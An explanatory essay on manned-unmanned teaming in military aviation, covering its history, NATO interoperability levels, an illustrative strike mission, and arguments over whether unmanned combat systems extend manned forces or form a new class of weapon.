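# Manned-Unmanned Teaming: Are Unmanned Combat Systems an Extension of Manned Forces or a Separate Class of Weapon?

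## What manned-unmanned teaming is and how a team works

In manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), also called crewed-uncrewed teaming, manned and unmanned platforms (aircraft, ships or ground vehicles) operate together on one mission. People in the manned platforms direct or supervise the unmanned ones. For example, a helicopter crew might send a drone over a ridge to look for tanks, or a fighter pilot might give orders to an uncrewed jet nearby. Most of the practice so far comes from aviation, but iHLS's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Demonstrated* describes a US Army exercise in which soldiers in modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled several robotic vehicles armed with machine guns from up to 2,000 metres away.

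An unmanned combat system is an armed or combat-support vehicle with nobody aboard, together with the communication links, control stations and people that operate it. If such a system always fights alongside a crew and under that crew's direction, one can argue that it is only an extension of the crew and that armed forces already know how to think about it. Critics of that argument hold that unmanned systems are a new class of weapon. Others accept the teams but expect them to be a temporary stage before forces led by machines. All three positions involve claims about how a team works.

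### Teaming and its neighbours

The US Army defines manned-unmanned teaming loosely. Its aviation school, quoted in Singh's *Increased effectiveness of manned-unmanned pairing will change war-fighting*, describes it as the "synchronised employment" of soldiers, manned and unmanned vehicles, robotics and sensors to improve understanding, lethality and survival. This definition does not require the manned side to direct anything. Hawkins (2014), in *Unmanned aircraft soar with new capabilities for Apache teaming*, reported that Army aviation had flown more than 5.85 million hours in teaming scenarios since 2007. That total is so large that the Army was probably counting almost any flight in which a helicopter and a drone shared a task. The narrower definition, which includes direction or supervision, is the one relevant to the dispute.

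In remote piloting, a person continuously controls the machine from a distance. Soldiers who fly a drone from a ground station on a mission of its own are piloting remotely, but this is not manned-unmanned teaming because the mission has no manned platform. A team may use remote piloting or supervisory control, in which a person gives the machine goals and limits and steps in when needed.

In a swarm, many unmanned vehicles coordinate with one another and do not each have an operator, whereas a team needs a link to somebody in the manned element. One formation can combine the two. According to Singh, the Indian manufacturer HAL planned a family of aircraft in which manned fighters would work with a drone called Warrior and with groups of 4 to 24 small swarming drones. Stassis (2026) reported in November, in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat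 maneuvers*, that the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), unmanned jets meant to fly with fighters, had flown in formation with each other under the control of autonomy software. This coordination among machines counts as teaming only if somebody in a manned aircraft is giving them their tasks.

A fully autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It could do this alone or in formation with a manned fighter, so the pilot's presence does not show that the pilot controls the attack.

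The usual way to describe that control is by a "loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, choosing to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the attack, but it goes ahead if the person does nothing. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The phrases concern the attack and not the flying. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself still has a human in the loop if somebody must approve each missile. (Governments define human control in other terms, and not all in the same ones.)

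### From Aphrodite to the loyal wingman

The US Navy flew aircraft by radio from a "mother" aircraft in the 1930s. The first attempt to do this in combat with heavy bombers came in the summer of 1944, when the US Army Air Forces had worn-out B-17s available and faced German targets too well protected for ordinary bombing. In Operation Aphrodite, mechanics stripped the bombers, packed each with 20,000 pounds of explosive, and fitted radio controls and two television cameras to show the instrument panel and the ground. A pilot and a flight engineer took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, handed control to the mother aircraft and bailed out. The mother aircraft's crew then had to steer the empty bomber into its target by television.

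The remote-control bombers' first mission, on 4 August 1944, was a complete failure, and so were the next 18 attacks, mostly because the controls failed and the bombers crashed, usually into the sea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Remote Control Bombers* (2010). In a parallel Navy project, the explosives went off before the crew could jump, killing Wilford Willy and Joseph P. Kennedy Jr., the future president's brother. General Carl Spaatz ended the launches on 27 January 1945, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Week in History aug 7*.

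In *The Big Picture*, written when he was the Army colonel responsible for drone requirements, Von Eschenbach calls the B-17 scheme one of the earliest examples of teaming. Singh prefers the example of 27 September 1944, when four TDR-1 attack drones flew 55 miles to Bougainville, in the Pacific, with an Avenger torpedo bomber. An operator in the Avenger's rear cockpit watched television pictures from the drones on a five-inch screen and steered them by radio. One drone was lost on the way, one crashed 30 yards from the gun position it was aimed at, one probably hit without doing much damage, and one exploded on the target. This seems the same in principle as Aphrodite, since in both a crew steered a nearby aircraft by television, though the TDR-1 worked better. Both were closer to guided missiles than to wingmen, because the drones were usually meant to fly into the target, although some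 TDR-1s later dropped bombs.

Modern manned-unmanned teaming began with helicopters. The Army started formal studies at Fort Rucker, Alabama, in 1997, and by 2005, Singh writes, it had shown that a Hunter drone could mark a target with a laser so that an attack helicopter could hit it from farther away. Hawkins dates the first video transmissions to helicopter pilots, sent through a ground station, to 2007. Henry (2008) explains in *Apache Helicopter Pilots Get Visual Aid* that crews of the Apache attack helicopter at that time still listened to a drone operator describe a target over the radio. On 31 January 2008 the Army showed live video from a Shadow drone in an Apache cockpit, and by the end of that year, according to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2009), the first battalion with the equipment had deployed.

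The Army took several more years to go from watching a drone's video to controlling the drone. *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* (Van Riper, 2014) describes two data links in use at the same time. One let crews of the older AH-64D Apache receive video, and the other let crews of the new AH-64E control the drone's sensors and flight from more than 50 kilometres away. In a 2013 trial, an AH-64E crew received video from a Gray Eagle, the Army's largest drone, more than 100 kilometres away and used it to direct artillery onto a target without leaving their assembly area.

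Whether those crews could also fire the drone's missiles is less clear. In May 2014, Lt. Col. Ed Vedder, whose battalion was the first to demonstrate the AH-64E with the Gray Eagle, said they could (Vergun, 2014, *Apache-UAV teaming combines 'best capabilities of man, machine'*). Five months later, Hawkins listed firing weapons from the drone among the Army's eventual plans. The equipment probably allowed it in principle before the Army had fully tested it.

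In these helicopter teams, a soldier on the ground was always ready to fly the drone. The loyal wingman, an unmanned combat aircraft that flies with a manned fighter and takes direction from it, mostly replaces that soldier with software. Singh traces the US Air Force's work on the idea to 2005 and describes later flights in which a converted F-16 stood in for the drone. Singh also notes that Russia flew its Okhotnik drone with a Su-57 fighter for about half an hour in September 2019. The CCA is the current American version. An F-22 pilot controlled an older MQ-20 drone from the cockpit in the autumn of 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-44A*. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot did the same in early October 2026 with a YFQ-44A, one of the CCA designs.

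### NATO's five levels of interoperability

When a helicopter crew borrows a drone, everyone involved has to know which of its functions the crew can use. NATO defines the terms for this in STANAG 4586, its agreement on the interfaces between drones and control stations. The wording below is from NATO's draft of the third edition. EverySpec's *STANAG 4586 Rev. 2012* dates the final text of that edition to November 2012, and the standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists a later edition from April 2017.

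| Level | NATO's wording | What an Apache crew would get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Indirect receipt and/or transmission of sensor product and associated metadata" | Drone video by way of somebody else, such as a ground station |
| 2 | "Direct receipt of sensor product data and associated metadata from the UAV" | Video straight from the drone |
| 3 | "Control and monitoring of the UAV payload" | Control of the camera, the laser or the weapons |
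| 4 | "Control and monitoring of the UAV", less launch and recovery | Control of the drone's route, height and speed |
| 5 | "Control and monitoring of UAV launch and recovery" | Control of take-off and landing |

NATO counts weapons as payload, so Level 3 includes control of weapons, though steering the aircraft requires a higher level. A crew with only Level 3 control could in principle launch a missile from an aircraft that somebody else is flying.

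People also disagree, mostly without noticing, about whether each level includes the ones below it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Interoperability Levels*, a slide from an older NATO briefing, each level from the third upwards contains the one before it. By the third edition, NATO had made the levels independent, so a crew can control a sensor without controlling the air vehicle, or the reverse. The older reading survives in GlobalSpec's summary of a NATO companion guide, which describes Level 5 as Level 4 plus launch and recovery, and in Singh, who describes the top level as total control. Singh also grades the 1944 Bougainville mission at Level 3, but Level 4 would fit better because the man in the Avenger steered the drones as well as working their cameras.

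The five levels describe which controls a given station holds, not how autonomous the drone is. A crew with Level 4 might steer the drone continuously, or might send it a route and look away for ten minutes. The levels also don't indicate whether a human is in, on or out of the loop.

NATO assumes that at Levels 3 to 5 the person in control may come from outside the unit that owns the drone. In Vergun's article, Vedder describes how this works with Apaches. The ground operator always has all five levels. The Apache pilot draws some waypoints, asks for Level 4, sends the drone down the route, chooses its speed and orbit, points its sensor at a map square, and soon hands control back. Vedder's pilots were comfortable with this after eight hours in a simulator and four hours of live training, but he added that the ground operators were good enough that the pilots usually left control to them.

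### One mission, step by step

Suppose a fighter pilot flying with two unmanned aircraft is ordered to destroy an air-defence radar. One aircraft, the scout, carries a camera and a receiver that picks up radar signals. The other, the shooter, carries a similar receiver and two missiles. The mission is invented, but most of its parts resemble things crews have done or tested.

Much of the tasking happens before takeoff, when planners load the routes, the boundaries the aircraft must not cross, and instructions for what to do if the radio link fails. In the air, the pilot marks an area on her display, orders the scout to search it and tells the shooter to stay back. The software on each aircraft turns the order into headings and altitudes and keeps the two apart, so she does not fly either one. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the F-22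 pilot in the October 2026 test acted as a "quarterback" who gave the drone high-level directives.

During the search the scout flies in front, where a hostile missile could destroy it without killing a pilot. A simple receiver gives only the direction of a radar, which is a line on the map. Receivers on two aircraft some distance apart give two lines, and the radar should be close to where they cross. The error grows with range. A bearing that is off by one degree puts the line about a kilometre out at 60 kilometres, so the machines improve the estimate by moving and measuring again. One of the Army pilots in Vergun's article had used three drones to triangulate a target for Air Force jets. The pilot flies her own aircraft, watches for threats to it, and decides whether to move the search elsewhere if nothing turns up.

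The team must then identify the target. The scout points its camera at the estimated position, and its software compares the signal and the image with stored examples and displays a match. The pilot looks at the picture to judge what the software may be unable to check, such as whether the target is a decoy, whether there is a village next to it, and whether an allied unit is operating similar equipment in the area. NATO's glossary separates classification (knowing what kind of thing a contact is) from targeting (reporting its position accurately enough for a weapon), and a team can get one right and the other wrong.

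The next step is permission to fire. Even when the shooter is within range and has the coordinates loaded, it waits until the pilot, who may need clearance from her own commander, approves the attack. This puts her in the loop. If she were on the loop, the shooter would display the planned attack, count down and fire unless she cancelled. If she were out of the loop, it would fire when its software found a match, and nobody could stop it. These terms describe only this step, and everything earlier in the mission could be identical in all three versions. For now the US Air Force keeps a person at this step. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target, and the Air Force stressed that it had retained human oversight of weapon release. However, the human's judgement is much easier when the target exists only in software than it would be over a real village.

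The shooter flies to its release point and launches, while the pilot watches and can call off the attack until launch. If the radar is on a truck, the truck may drive away after she approves the attack. Whether the shooter should follow it depends on what she approved. Perhaps it should if she approved an attack on that vehicle, but not if she approved an attack on that spot. The link may also fail after she has approved the attack but before the shooter has fired. NATO requires a drone that loses its link to carry out recovery actions automatically. The operator chooses these actions during planning, including how much weight to give safety relative to finishing the mission. A human therefore decides what the drone does after it loses its link, but possibly hours earlier and without knowing the circumstances.

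Afterwards the scout photographs the site, and the pilot judges from the pictures whether the radar is destroyed or the second missile is needed. She then sends both aircraft home. They fly the return route themselves and land automatically or under a ground crew's control, so she never needs Level 5.

Engineers who design such teams divide the labour in far more detail. Drake, Gatlin and colleagues (2022), in *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft*, analysed a Marine Corps mission in which a manned aircraft launches its own drone to find and strike targets. They broke the mission into tasks such as observing, assessing, reporting and destroying, then worked out which capacities each task requires and which team members could perform it. Their method rests on three properties: observability, predictability and directability. In the radar mission, these mean that the pilot can see what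 the shooter is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and change it. The moving truck is a failure of predictability, because the pilot has a clear picture and a working link but still may not know what her approval will lead to.

### Four questions in one

To ask whether the shooter in that mission is an extension of the fighter is really to ask several things at once.

One question is who decides to attack. The pilot approved the shot, which favours the "longer arm" view, but her approval would support that view less if it covered any radar in a wide area for the next hour.

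Another question is whether the machine needs a manned platform, which is easy to confuse with who decides. The pilot could have approved the same shot from a ground station, provided the link held. When the Apache pilots left the drone's flying to soldiers on the ground, there was ample human control, but only some of it came from the helicopter. A drone needs a manned aircraft only if the aircraft contributes something besides a person, such as a short-range link that is harder to jam or a better view of the fight.

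Unmanned systems may also change how wars start and are fought. The scout went where a commander might not have sent a crew. If the same is true of whole campaigns, unmanned systems could change what governments are willing to attempt, even if pilots tightly control each shot.

Last is whether unmanned systems need their own rules and organisation, meaning their own law, units, training and chain of command.

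The answers can differ. An air force might require a person to approve every missile launch but find that the person can do this just as well from the ground. The drone would then extend human command but not the manned aircraft. A drone that is useless without a fighter beside it might still make a government more willing to go to war. The organisational answer can also differ from the others. In 2014, as Vergun reported, the US Army was moving drones that had once belonged to military intelligence into its combat brigades, including the aviation brigades that fly its helicopters. The move gave the drones new commanders without in itself changing the aircraft.

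## The case that unmanned combat systems extend manned ones

People who regard an armed drone as an extension of its crew argue from where the crew sits, what the machine does, or who is responsible for the result. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong, of the National Defence University of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote in the PLA's newspaper, 解放军报 (2023), that unmanned platforms should be good enough to serve manned ones as a "partner" and an extended "arm". General Mark Welsh, then head of the US Air Force, made a similar claim about history. He called remotely piloted aircraft "a natural evolution in warfare", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Natural Evolution*, and said they let the service do what it had always done, only better.

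### The crew has moved

A pilot flies the Predator or the Reaper, the best-known American armed drones, for the whole flight with help from a sensor operator. The two sit in a ground station, often in the United States, where they steer, point the camera and release the weapon. Air Forces Southern, a regional command of the US Air Force, calls it a myth that such aircraft fly themselves. In many modern fighters, the pilot's stick also sends electrical signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces with no mechanical link to the stick. A Reaper pilot's signals travel much farther, but arguably the distance is the only difference. Chen and Stewart (2025) cite a PLA researcher who says that today's drones separate the person from the machine only physically.

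*海上无人力量加速发展* (许, 2026), an article on unmanned naval forces, reports that an Iranian drone shot down a US Apache helicopter near the Strait of Hormuz on 8 June 2026. The US Navy's Task Force 59 then used a remotely controlled boat to pick up the two aviators. Most people would say that the Navy rescued them, even though the boat had no crew, which fits the argument that unmanned systems extend manned ones.

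The argument also draws on staffing. Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military technology, points out in The Strategy Bridge's *The Human Factor in the “Unmanned” Systems of the People's Liberation Army* that large drones such as the Predator often need more people than a typical manned aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Word Choice Matters* notes the US Air Force's position that remote operation takes at least as many people as flying with a pilot in the cockpit. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said each remotely operated aircraft needs more than 80 people, according to Defense One's *A drone by any other name is … an RPA?* (2014).

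Dempsey's figure of 80 people includes those who maintain the aircraft and analyse its data. A fighter has mechanics and analysts too, so it would be unfair to compare the 80 with one person in a cockpit. Endurance also raises the number, because a drone that stays up for 24 hours needs six people, in three eight-hour shifts, just to fly it and work its sensors. Most of the 80, such as the mechanics, have no say in what a missile hits. The headcount shows that people run these systems, but it is weak evidence of how closely anyone controls a particular shot.

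The staffing argument is also specific to one kind of drone. A Reaper has a crew of two, but the fighter pilot in the radar mission directed two unmanned aircraft while flying her own. The argument is therefore weakest for loyal wingmen, the clearest case of teaming. It may also weaken for older designs. *有人/无人机智能协同* (吕, 冉 and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on teaming, reports that ground operators still control most drones and that some drones need two or more. But Deptula (2017), in *Consolidating the Revolution*, urges the Pentagon to automate landing and the control of several aircraft at once, partly to save manpower. Deptula, a retired Air Force general, is one of the firmest believers in the relocated crew, so he evidently doesn't think the case depends on keeping crews large.

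Ferguson (2025), in *Ghost in the Machine*, disputes the assumption that the United States can win wars with more machines and fewer people. He argues that when a war is existential and the two sides have similar technology, each escalates until only large numbers of people can settle it. Even if he is right that drones won't replace soldiers in such a war, that wouldn't show that any given drone is an extension of its crew, since an army could field millions of soldiers alongside machines that choose their own targets.

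### Why the US Air Force said "remotely piloted"

Much of the argument about the crew was about names. According to Matisek (2017), the Pentagon replaced the older term "unmanned aerial vehicle" (UAV) with "unmanned aircraft system" (UAS) in its 2005 roadmap, to match the Federal Aviation Administration's usage, and then moved slowly towards "remotely piloted aircraft" (RPA). The change from "vehicle" to "system" was meant to include the ground stations and the people. Deptula says it failed because people read "unmanned" and concluded that the aircraft were fully autonomous. He also objects to "drone", which in military usage means a flying target.

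Dempsey objected to "unmanned" and "drone" because he thought they suggested machines making their own decisions and carrying out strikes "without oversight by responsible human beings". By this explanation, the Air Force changed the term to correct a factual error.

The Air Force probably had other reasons as well. Zwicky (2012), a linguist, compared "unmanned" with "remotely piloted", the term preferred by General Norton Schwartz, who led the Air Force before Welsh. Both terms accurately describe a Predator, but "unmanned" draws attention to the absence of a crew on board, and "remotely piloted" to the trained officer directing the aircraft. Zwicky found it unsurprising that Schwartz wanted to stress the officer. The Air Force was also having trouble finding and keeping drone crews. Kania mentions reports that pilots resisted the work and that drone pilots were sometimes looked down on,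 so a name that included "piloted" could help.

The new term never fully replaced the old ones. A U.S. Air Force strategy document used both RPA and UAV and said the terms were still evolving. Defense One said Dempsey's choice was technically more accurate but unlikely to catch on, since all the services, including the Air Force, still called their aircraft unmanned.

A better objection to "remotely piloted" than habit is that it describes a method of control, which engineers can change with new software while the airframe stays the same. In CNAS's *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), the defence analyst Paul Scharre accepts the term for Predators and Reapers, which pilots fly by stick and rudder, but calls the Global Hawk's status "a bit murkier". That large reconnaissance drone mostly flies itself, and a person directs it with a keyboard and mouse. Kania prefers "uninhabited",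 a distinction she credits to Scharre. It seems the most defensible of the terms, because it means only that nobody is aboard.

The Global Hawk also points to the main weakness in the argument from the crew. A Reaper's crew chooses where the aircraft flies, where the camera looks, which object is the target and whether to shoot. The Global Hawk's software does most of the flying, and a loyal wingman's software may also run the search and suggest the target. As the software takes on more, the crew is still elsewhere but has less to do. Zhao and Lü want this shift. They warn in 解放军报 that drones wholly dependent on people in the manned aircraft would struggle to keep up with a fast-changing fight, so their extended arm needs to make some decisions itself.

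*关注无人精确毁伤作战* (王 and 闫, 2026), an October article on precision attack by unmanned forces, goes further than earlier Chinese writing. It describes these forces as rising from an auxiliary role to a key one, and calls for swarms that depend less on orders from the rear and reorganise themselves to keep fighting when a link is cut. Because the article is about what the PLA should build, it isn't evidence that the PLA has built such swarms. But it is a reason to treat the claim about physical separation as a claim about the present, as the word "today's" implies, especially since PLA plans also describe people and machines reversing roles.

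A defender can answer that crews gave up steering long ago, when they switched on the first autopilots, and nobody thought the crew had disappeared. In War on the Rocks' *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, Scharre warns against "conflating robots with warfighters" and against expecting unmanned aircraft to be fully autonomous. One can read this as saying that the machine replaces an aircraft while the person who fights remains, so what matters is who keeps the decision to attack. This is a good reply, but it abandons the claim that the crew's location settles the question.

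### Old jobs at longer range

The second argument is based on the job a system does, regardless of whether it has a crew. A camera or a missile works the same way whatever aircraft carries it, and Deptula concludes that for the people on the receiving end "the effect is the same". In the Chinese concepts described in CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025), the manned fighter stays outside the reach of enemy weapons and sends orders to drones farther forward. Commanders have long used missiles to hit targets, and decoys to draw fire, in places too dangerous for a crew. Mets, in *RPAs*, admits that finding old precedents for everything new is a historian's "occupational disease", but still finds that remotely piloted aircraft are in one way a continuation.

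The best precedent is the cruise missile. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar at a known position 900 kilometres away with a Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile. Planners load the radar's position and a route, and get permission to fire. The missile flies the route in about an hour, correcting its own course, and hits the radar. Nobody is aboard or steering it, yet everyone treats the strike as the commander's because people chose the target and the missile only navigated to it.

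Now suppose the commander sends a drone with a bomb to the same radar. Planners load the same position and a similar route. The drone flies there, drops the bomb on the coordinates and comes home. People have decided as much as they did with the Tomahawk. If the link works, they have more control, because they can look at the site through the drone's camera and cancel the attack at any time before the drone releases the bomb. It would be odd to call the drone a new kind of agent if the missile is an ordinary weapon.

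This part of the argument seems right when the target is fixed. But a drone can also wait over an area and look for something to attack, which is largely why commanders want it.

| | Tomahawk sent to a known radar | Drone sent to the same radar | Drone sent to hunt for radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people specify | A position | A position | A type of target, an area and a time limit |
| What the software works out | How to follow the route and hit the position | How to follow the route and hit the position | All of that, and which objects match |
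| What people may not know at launch | Whether the radar has moved | Whether the radar has moved | Which object the drone will find |

An example shows why the last column is different. Suppose an area contains 2,000 vehicles, one of which carries the radar. The drone's software always recognises the radar but also mistakes one in a thousand ordinary vehicles for it. On average, it will report three matches, two of them wrong. (The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real targets are rare.) If a person has to approve each attack, she has a chance to reject the wrong matches. If not, the commander has authorised attacks on vehicles that no human has looked at. The commander who sent the Tomahawk faced a different risk, that something other than the target might be at the chosen location an hour later.

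The line between missile and drone is blurred. Newer Tomahawks can circle while controllers send them a new target, but people still supply that target. The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar drone that Kania says the PLA reverse-engineered as the ASN-301, is a harder case because it can wait in the air for a radar to switch on and then dive at it. One could cite the Harpy as proof that weapons that search for targets are not new, but it doesn't show that a crew chooses the target, and critics of autonomous weapons would cite it as evidence against treating such weapons as an extension of manned forces.

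Defenders of this view have a better precedent in manned aviation. Commanders have often sent pilots to patrol an area and attack whatever enemy vehicles they found, so a drone that hunts this way is doing an old job. But in the manned version, a person in the cockpit decided which vehicles to attack. To show that drones extend the *crew*, defenders must show both that the job is old and that the crew still does it.

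Deptula's own account contains much of this objection. He writes that putting the camera and the missile on one aircraft "fundamentally changed what it means to conduct an airstrike". In the Second World War, it could take many weeks for one aircraft to photograph a target, people on the ground to develop and study the film, and other aircraft to attack. A Predator can find and hit a target within minutes. The effect is still the same if "effect" means the explosion. The change is in the waiting and watching beforehand, which is where the comparison with a missile is weakest. But Deptula argues that the waiting favours human control. The crew can hold off until the surroundings are clear, and sometimes lawyers and other experts join the discussion, which a pilot over the target would rarely have time for. A drone that loiters may therefore get more human judgement than a missile does as long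 as people are watching, but if software does the watching, loitering gives it more time to find things to attack.

### Command and responsibility

The remaining argument is about authority. A drone has no rank and cannot be punished, so whoever orders its use remains responsible. Dempsey said that the same standards apply to a remotely piloted aircraft as to any other weapon. Lawyers already count a drone as a military aircraft if it is under military command and meets certain other conditions. If the commander's duties are unchanged, armed forces can fit unmanned aircraft into their existing doctrine and training. Deptula, for example, wants medium-sized and larger drones in a joint campaign to come under the officer who directs the campaign's other air forces, not under individual units.

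The wingman is the obvious part of existing doctrine to reuse. *The Challenge of Operating Integrated Manned and Unmanned Systems* (Conway, 2019) describes how the role began with a second pilot who flew close behind the leader and watched for threats. Data links later let the two aircraft fly many miles apart, and the wingman's main purpose became adding firepower. The unmanned loyal wingman is the next step, a wingman "that does as it is told" and is not distracted by fear. A pilot who has learned to lead a formation would already have most of the habits needed to lead one.

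Conway's history also presents a problem for the analogy, because an important part of the human wingman's job was to notice when the leader had missed something or made a mistake. A machine that simply obeys doesn't do that, so the leader loses a check on her judgement. Engineers could program in some warnings, but then the machine would do somewhat more than it is told.

The evidence is mixed on whether training and doctrine carry over from manned to unmanned systems. According to The Strategy Bridge, the PLA ran its first course for drone operators and technicians in 1994 at its Army Artillery Academy, which suggests that it saw drones as a new way for gunners to find targets. Li Hao, a PLA Air Force pilot who could no longer fly manned aircraft, moved to drones in 2010 and became one of the service's leading drone pilots. His experience was evidently useful, but he also helped write training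 requirements because standard materials were lacking. In the mid-2000s, instruction had often relied on what one person knew. Li Changyong, an army battalion commander, compiled lengthy operating regulations for his unit's drones after taking command in 2012.

The Americans were not much better organised. Deptula complains that the Pentagon introduced drones in wartime without developing their doctrine, organisation and staffing in a coordinated way, and that each service largely went its own way. He also warns against treating them as traditional fighters. Conway expects that training, testing and proving tactics for teams will add "a whole new level of complexity". Zhao and Lü call teaming a new form of coordination, and advise commanders to avoid it when the older method, in which each side works separately to a plan, would work better. In June, 解放军报's *以系统思维推进无人智能作战力量建设* (2026) went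 much further and called the building of intelligent unmanned forces a systemic remaking of military theory, organisation and thinking. That is probably a little exaggerated, since military newspapers often describe reform in such terms. Still, the people closest to the work mostly seem to think that responsibility carries over from manned forces to unmanned ones more easily than established practice does.

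Laird (2024), in *Autonomous Systems and Manned Platforms*, objects to the wingman model on different grounds. He observes that people discussing teaming usually picture the autonomous system as "slaved" to a manned aircraft, and he wants planners to move on to combined operations. In his view, using these machines as an extension of manned forces is only one option, and perhaps not the most useful one.

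The more serious difficulty is that an officer may hold formal command without being able to exercise it. Zhao and Lü propose software that assesses threats, predicts how the situation will develop and generates a plan, so that the commander can concentrate on the most important decisions. They cite a foreign system that lets one air mission commander manage several drones and prompts the commander for confirmation when the mission reaches a decision point. This could free a pilot to think, or it could leave her under fire with ten seconds to accept a recommendation she cannot check. The chain of command would be the same in both cases. Xu writes that rules of engagement and legal responsibility for autonomous systems lag badly behind the technology, so it may not be clear in advance who would answer for a wrong recommendation that the pilot accepted. An armed force can always name a responsible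 officer, but she could have prevented the mistake only if she had enough information, time and authority.

### Without the link, or without the decision

All three arguments depend, to different degrees, on a working connection between people and machine. While the link is down, the argument from the relocated crew doesn't apply, because nobody elsewhere is flying the aircraft. Under water, having no link is close to normal. 许 describes communication there as a long-standing obstacle and says that remote coordination of very large unmanned submarines is still hard to achieve. A submarine that receives no communication for days isn't remotely piloted in any useful sense. It could still be an extension of a commander, as a cruise missile is, if people chose its target before it left.

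The view would be weakened more if software selected a target and attacked it without anyone's approval. Its supporters could still say that the bomb does a familiar job and that an officer is responsible for sending the drone, much as an officer is responsible for laying a minefield. But they would have to concede that the crew did not choose the attack, and that Dempsey's reason for rejecting the word "unmanned" no longer applied. Mandle (2026), writing for the US Army War College, argues that drones have so far been an evolution within the larger information revolution and have not made conventional forces obsolete, but he allows that full autonomy might make them revolutionary.

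Whether a drone has a working link is also a separate question from whether a person decides what it attacks. A drone that loses its link after a person has approved an attack on a fixed radar is in roughly the same position as a Tomahawk in flight. The comparison fails if the drone's software picks the targets, even if the link is perfect and an officer is watching the video.

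## The case that they are a separate class of weapon

In *20YY*, Work and Brimley (2014) expected unmanned and autonomous systems to be central to a new way of fighting. They called this way of fighting "20YY" to avoid arguing about which decade it would arrive in. The US armed forces already owned thousands of drones, but Work and Brimley thought the services had barely begun to use them. The services had bought most of these drones for work too dull, dirty or dangerous for people, and so regarded them as adjuncts to manned systems. Work became US Deputy Secretary of Defense soon after the paper appeared.

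Their case, like most later versions of it, combines claims about vehicles with nobody aboard and claims about software that chooses what to attack. These features don't always occur together. The Reaper, for example, has nobody aboard, but people choose its targets.

### An aircraft without a pilot's limits

A fighter pilot needs an ejection seat, a canopy, oxygen, displays and an aircraft large enough to hold them. The pilot also limits how hard the aircraft can turn, because even a trained pilot in an anti-g suit can withstand only about nine times the force of gravity, and only briefly. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g√(n² − 1)), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight. At 250 metres per second, a 9 g turn has a radius of about 710 metres and an 18 g turn about 355. An unmanned fighter strong enough for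 18 g could turn more tightly than any manned one at the same speed.

Byrnes (2014), then a US Air Force captain, imagined such an aircraft in *Nightfall*. He called it FQ-X and made it small, fast and stealthy, with a cannon accurate enough to hit a chosen part of an enemy's engine. He estimated that two cannon rounds would cost $20, compared with about $300,000 for a short-range missile.

An aircraft with nobody aboard also doesn't have to come back. Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026) gives the CCA a combat radius of 700 nautical miles, which is how far it can fly out, fight and still return. A commander willing to lose the aircraft could send it roughly twice as far.

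The difference may be larger still in peacetime. Pilots lose their skills if they don't fly, but Byrnes pointed out that an autonomous aircraft could "sit on a shelf" without losing any of its abilities. Budget cuts had recently grounded 17 American squadrons and damaged their readiness. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* attributes a similar idea to analysts at RAND, a research institute, who suggest storing such aircraft for years, like missiles, and testing them occasionally. Long-term storage would probably work less well for loyal wingmen, because the pilots who lead them need to practise with them.

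Actual designs use only some of this freedom. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*, General Atomics based its CCA, the YFQ-42A, on an earlier drone designed more for endurance than for speed and manoeuvrability. Scharre writes in *Ground Robotics* that removing the person improves performance less as the vehicle gets larger. If the pilot's seat, canopy and other equipment weigh 400 kilograms, they make up a fifth of a two-tonne aircraft but only about 3 per cent of a 13-tonne fighter.

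The difference in price is easier to see.

| Aircraft | Cost of one | Number for the price of one F-35A |
|---|---|---|
| F-35A, a manned fighter | About $82.5 million | 1 |
| CCA, first version | Under $30 million | About 3 |
| MQ-58 Valkyrie, an unmanned jet | $6–8 million | 10 to 13 |

Breaking Defense inferred the CCA figure from the Air Force's statement to reporters in June 2026 that it was meeting its target of about a third of the cost of an F-35. The Air Force won't publish the actual cost. *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives estimates from $5 million to $30 million. The Valkyrie's price comes from Trevithick's *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* (2026). On top of the purchase price, the Air Force has asked for about $1.4 billion to develop CCAs in fiscal 2027 alone, which is more than $9 million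 for each of the first 150 aircraft.

Most of the $55 million saving probably comes from building a less capable aircraft with fewer safeguards, not from removing the ejection seat. That is tolerable because a crash kills nobody on board. When a YFQ-42A prototype crashed earlier in 2026, the Air Force grounded the type for a month and then ordered it into production anyway. The officer in charge said the crash had played no part in the decision. Removing the crew allows designers to build a cheaper aircraft but doesn't guarantee that they will, and Work and Brimley conceded that some advanced unmanned systems might cost about as much as manned ones.

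### Aircraft that commanders can afford to lose

Low cost matters to the argument mainly because it changes what commanders will risk. In *Robotics on the Battlefield*, Scharre (2014) listed the advantages of single vehicles as range, persistence and daring. By "daring" he meant roughly that, as a summary from the think tank CNAS (2014) puts it, forces can send robots on "dangerous or even suicidal missions" because nobody is aboard. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, Scharre (2014) turned to swarms and argued that large numbers of cooperating robots would bring mass back to the battlefield.

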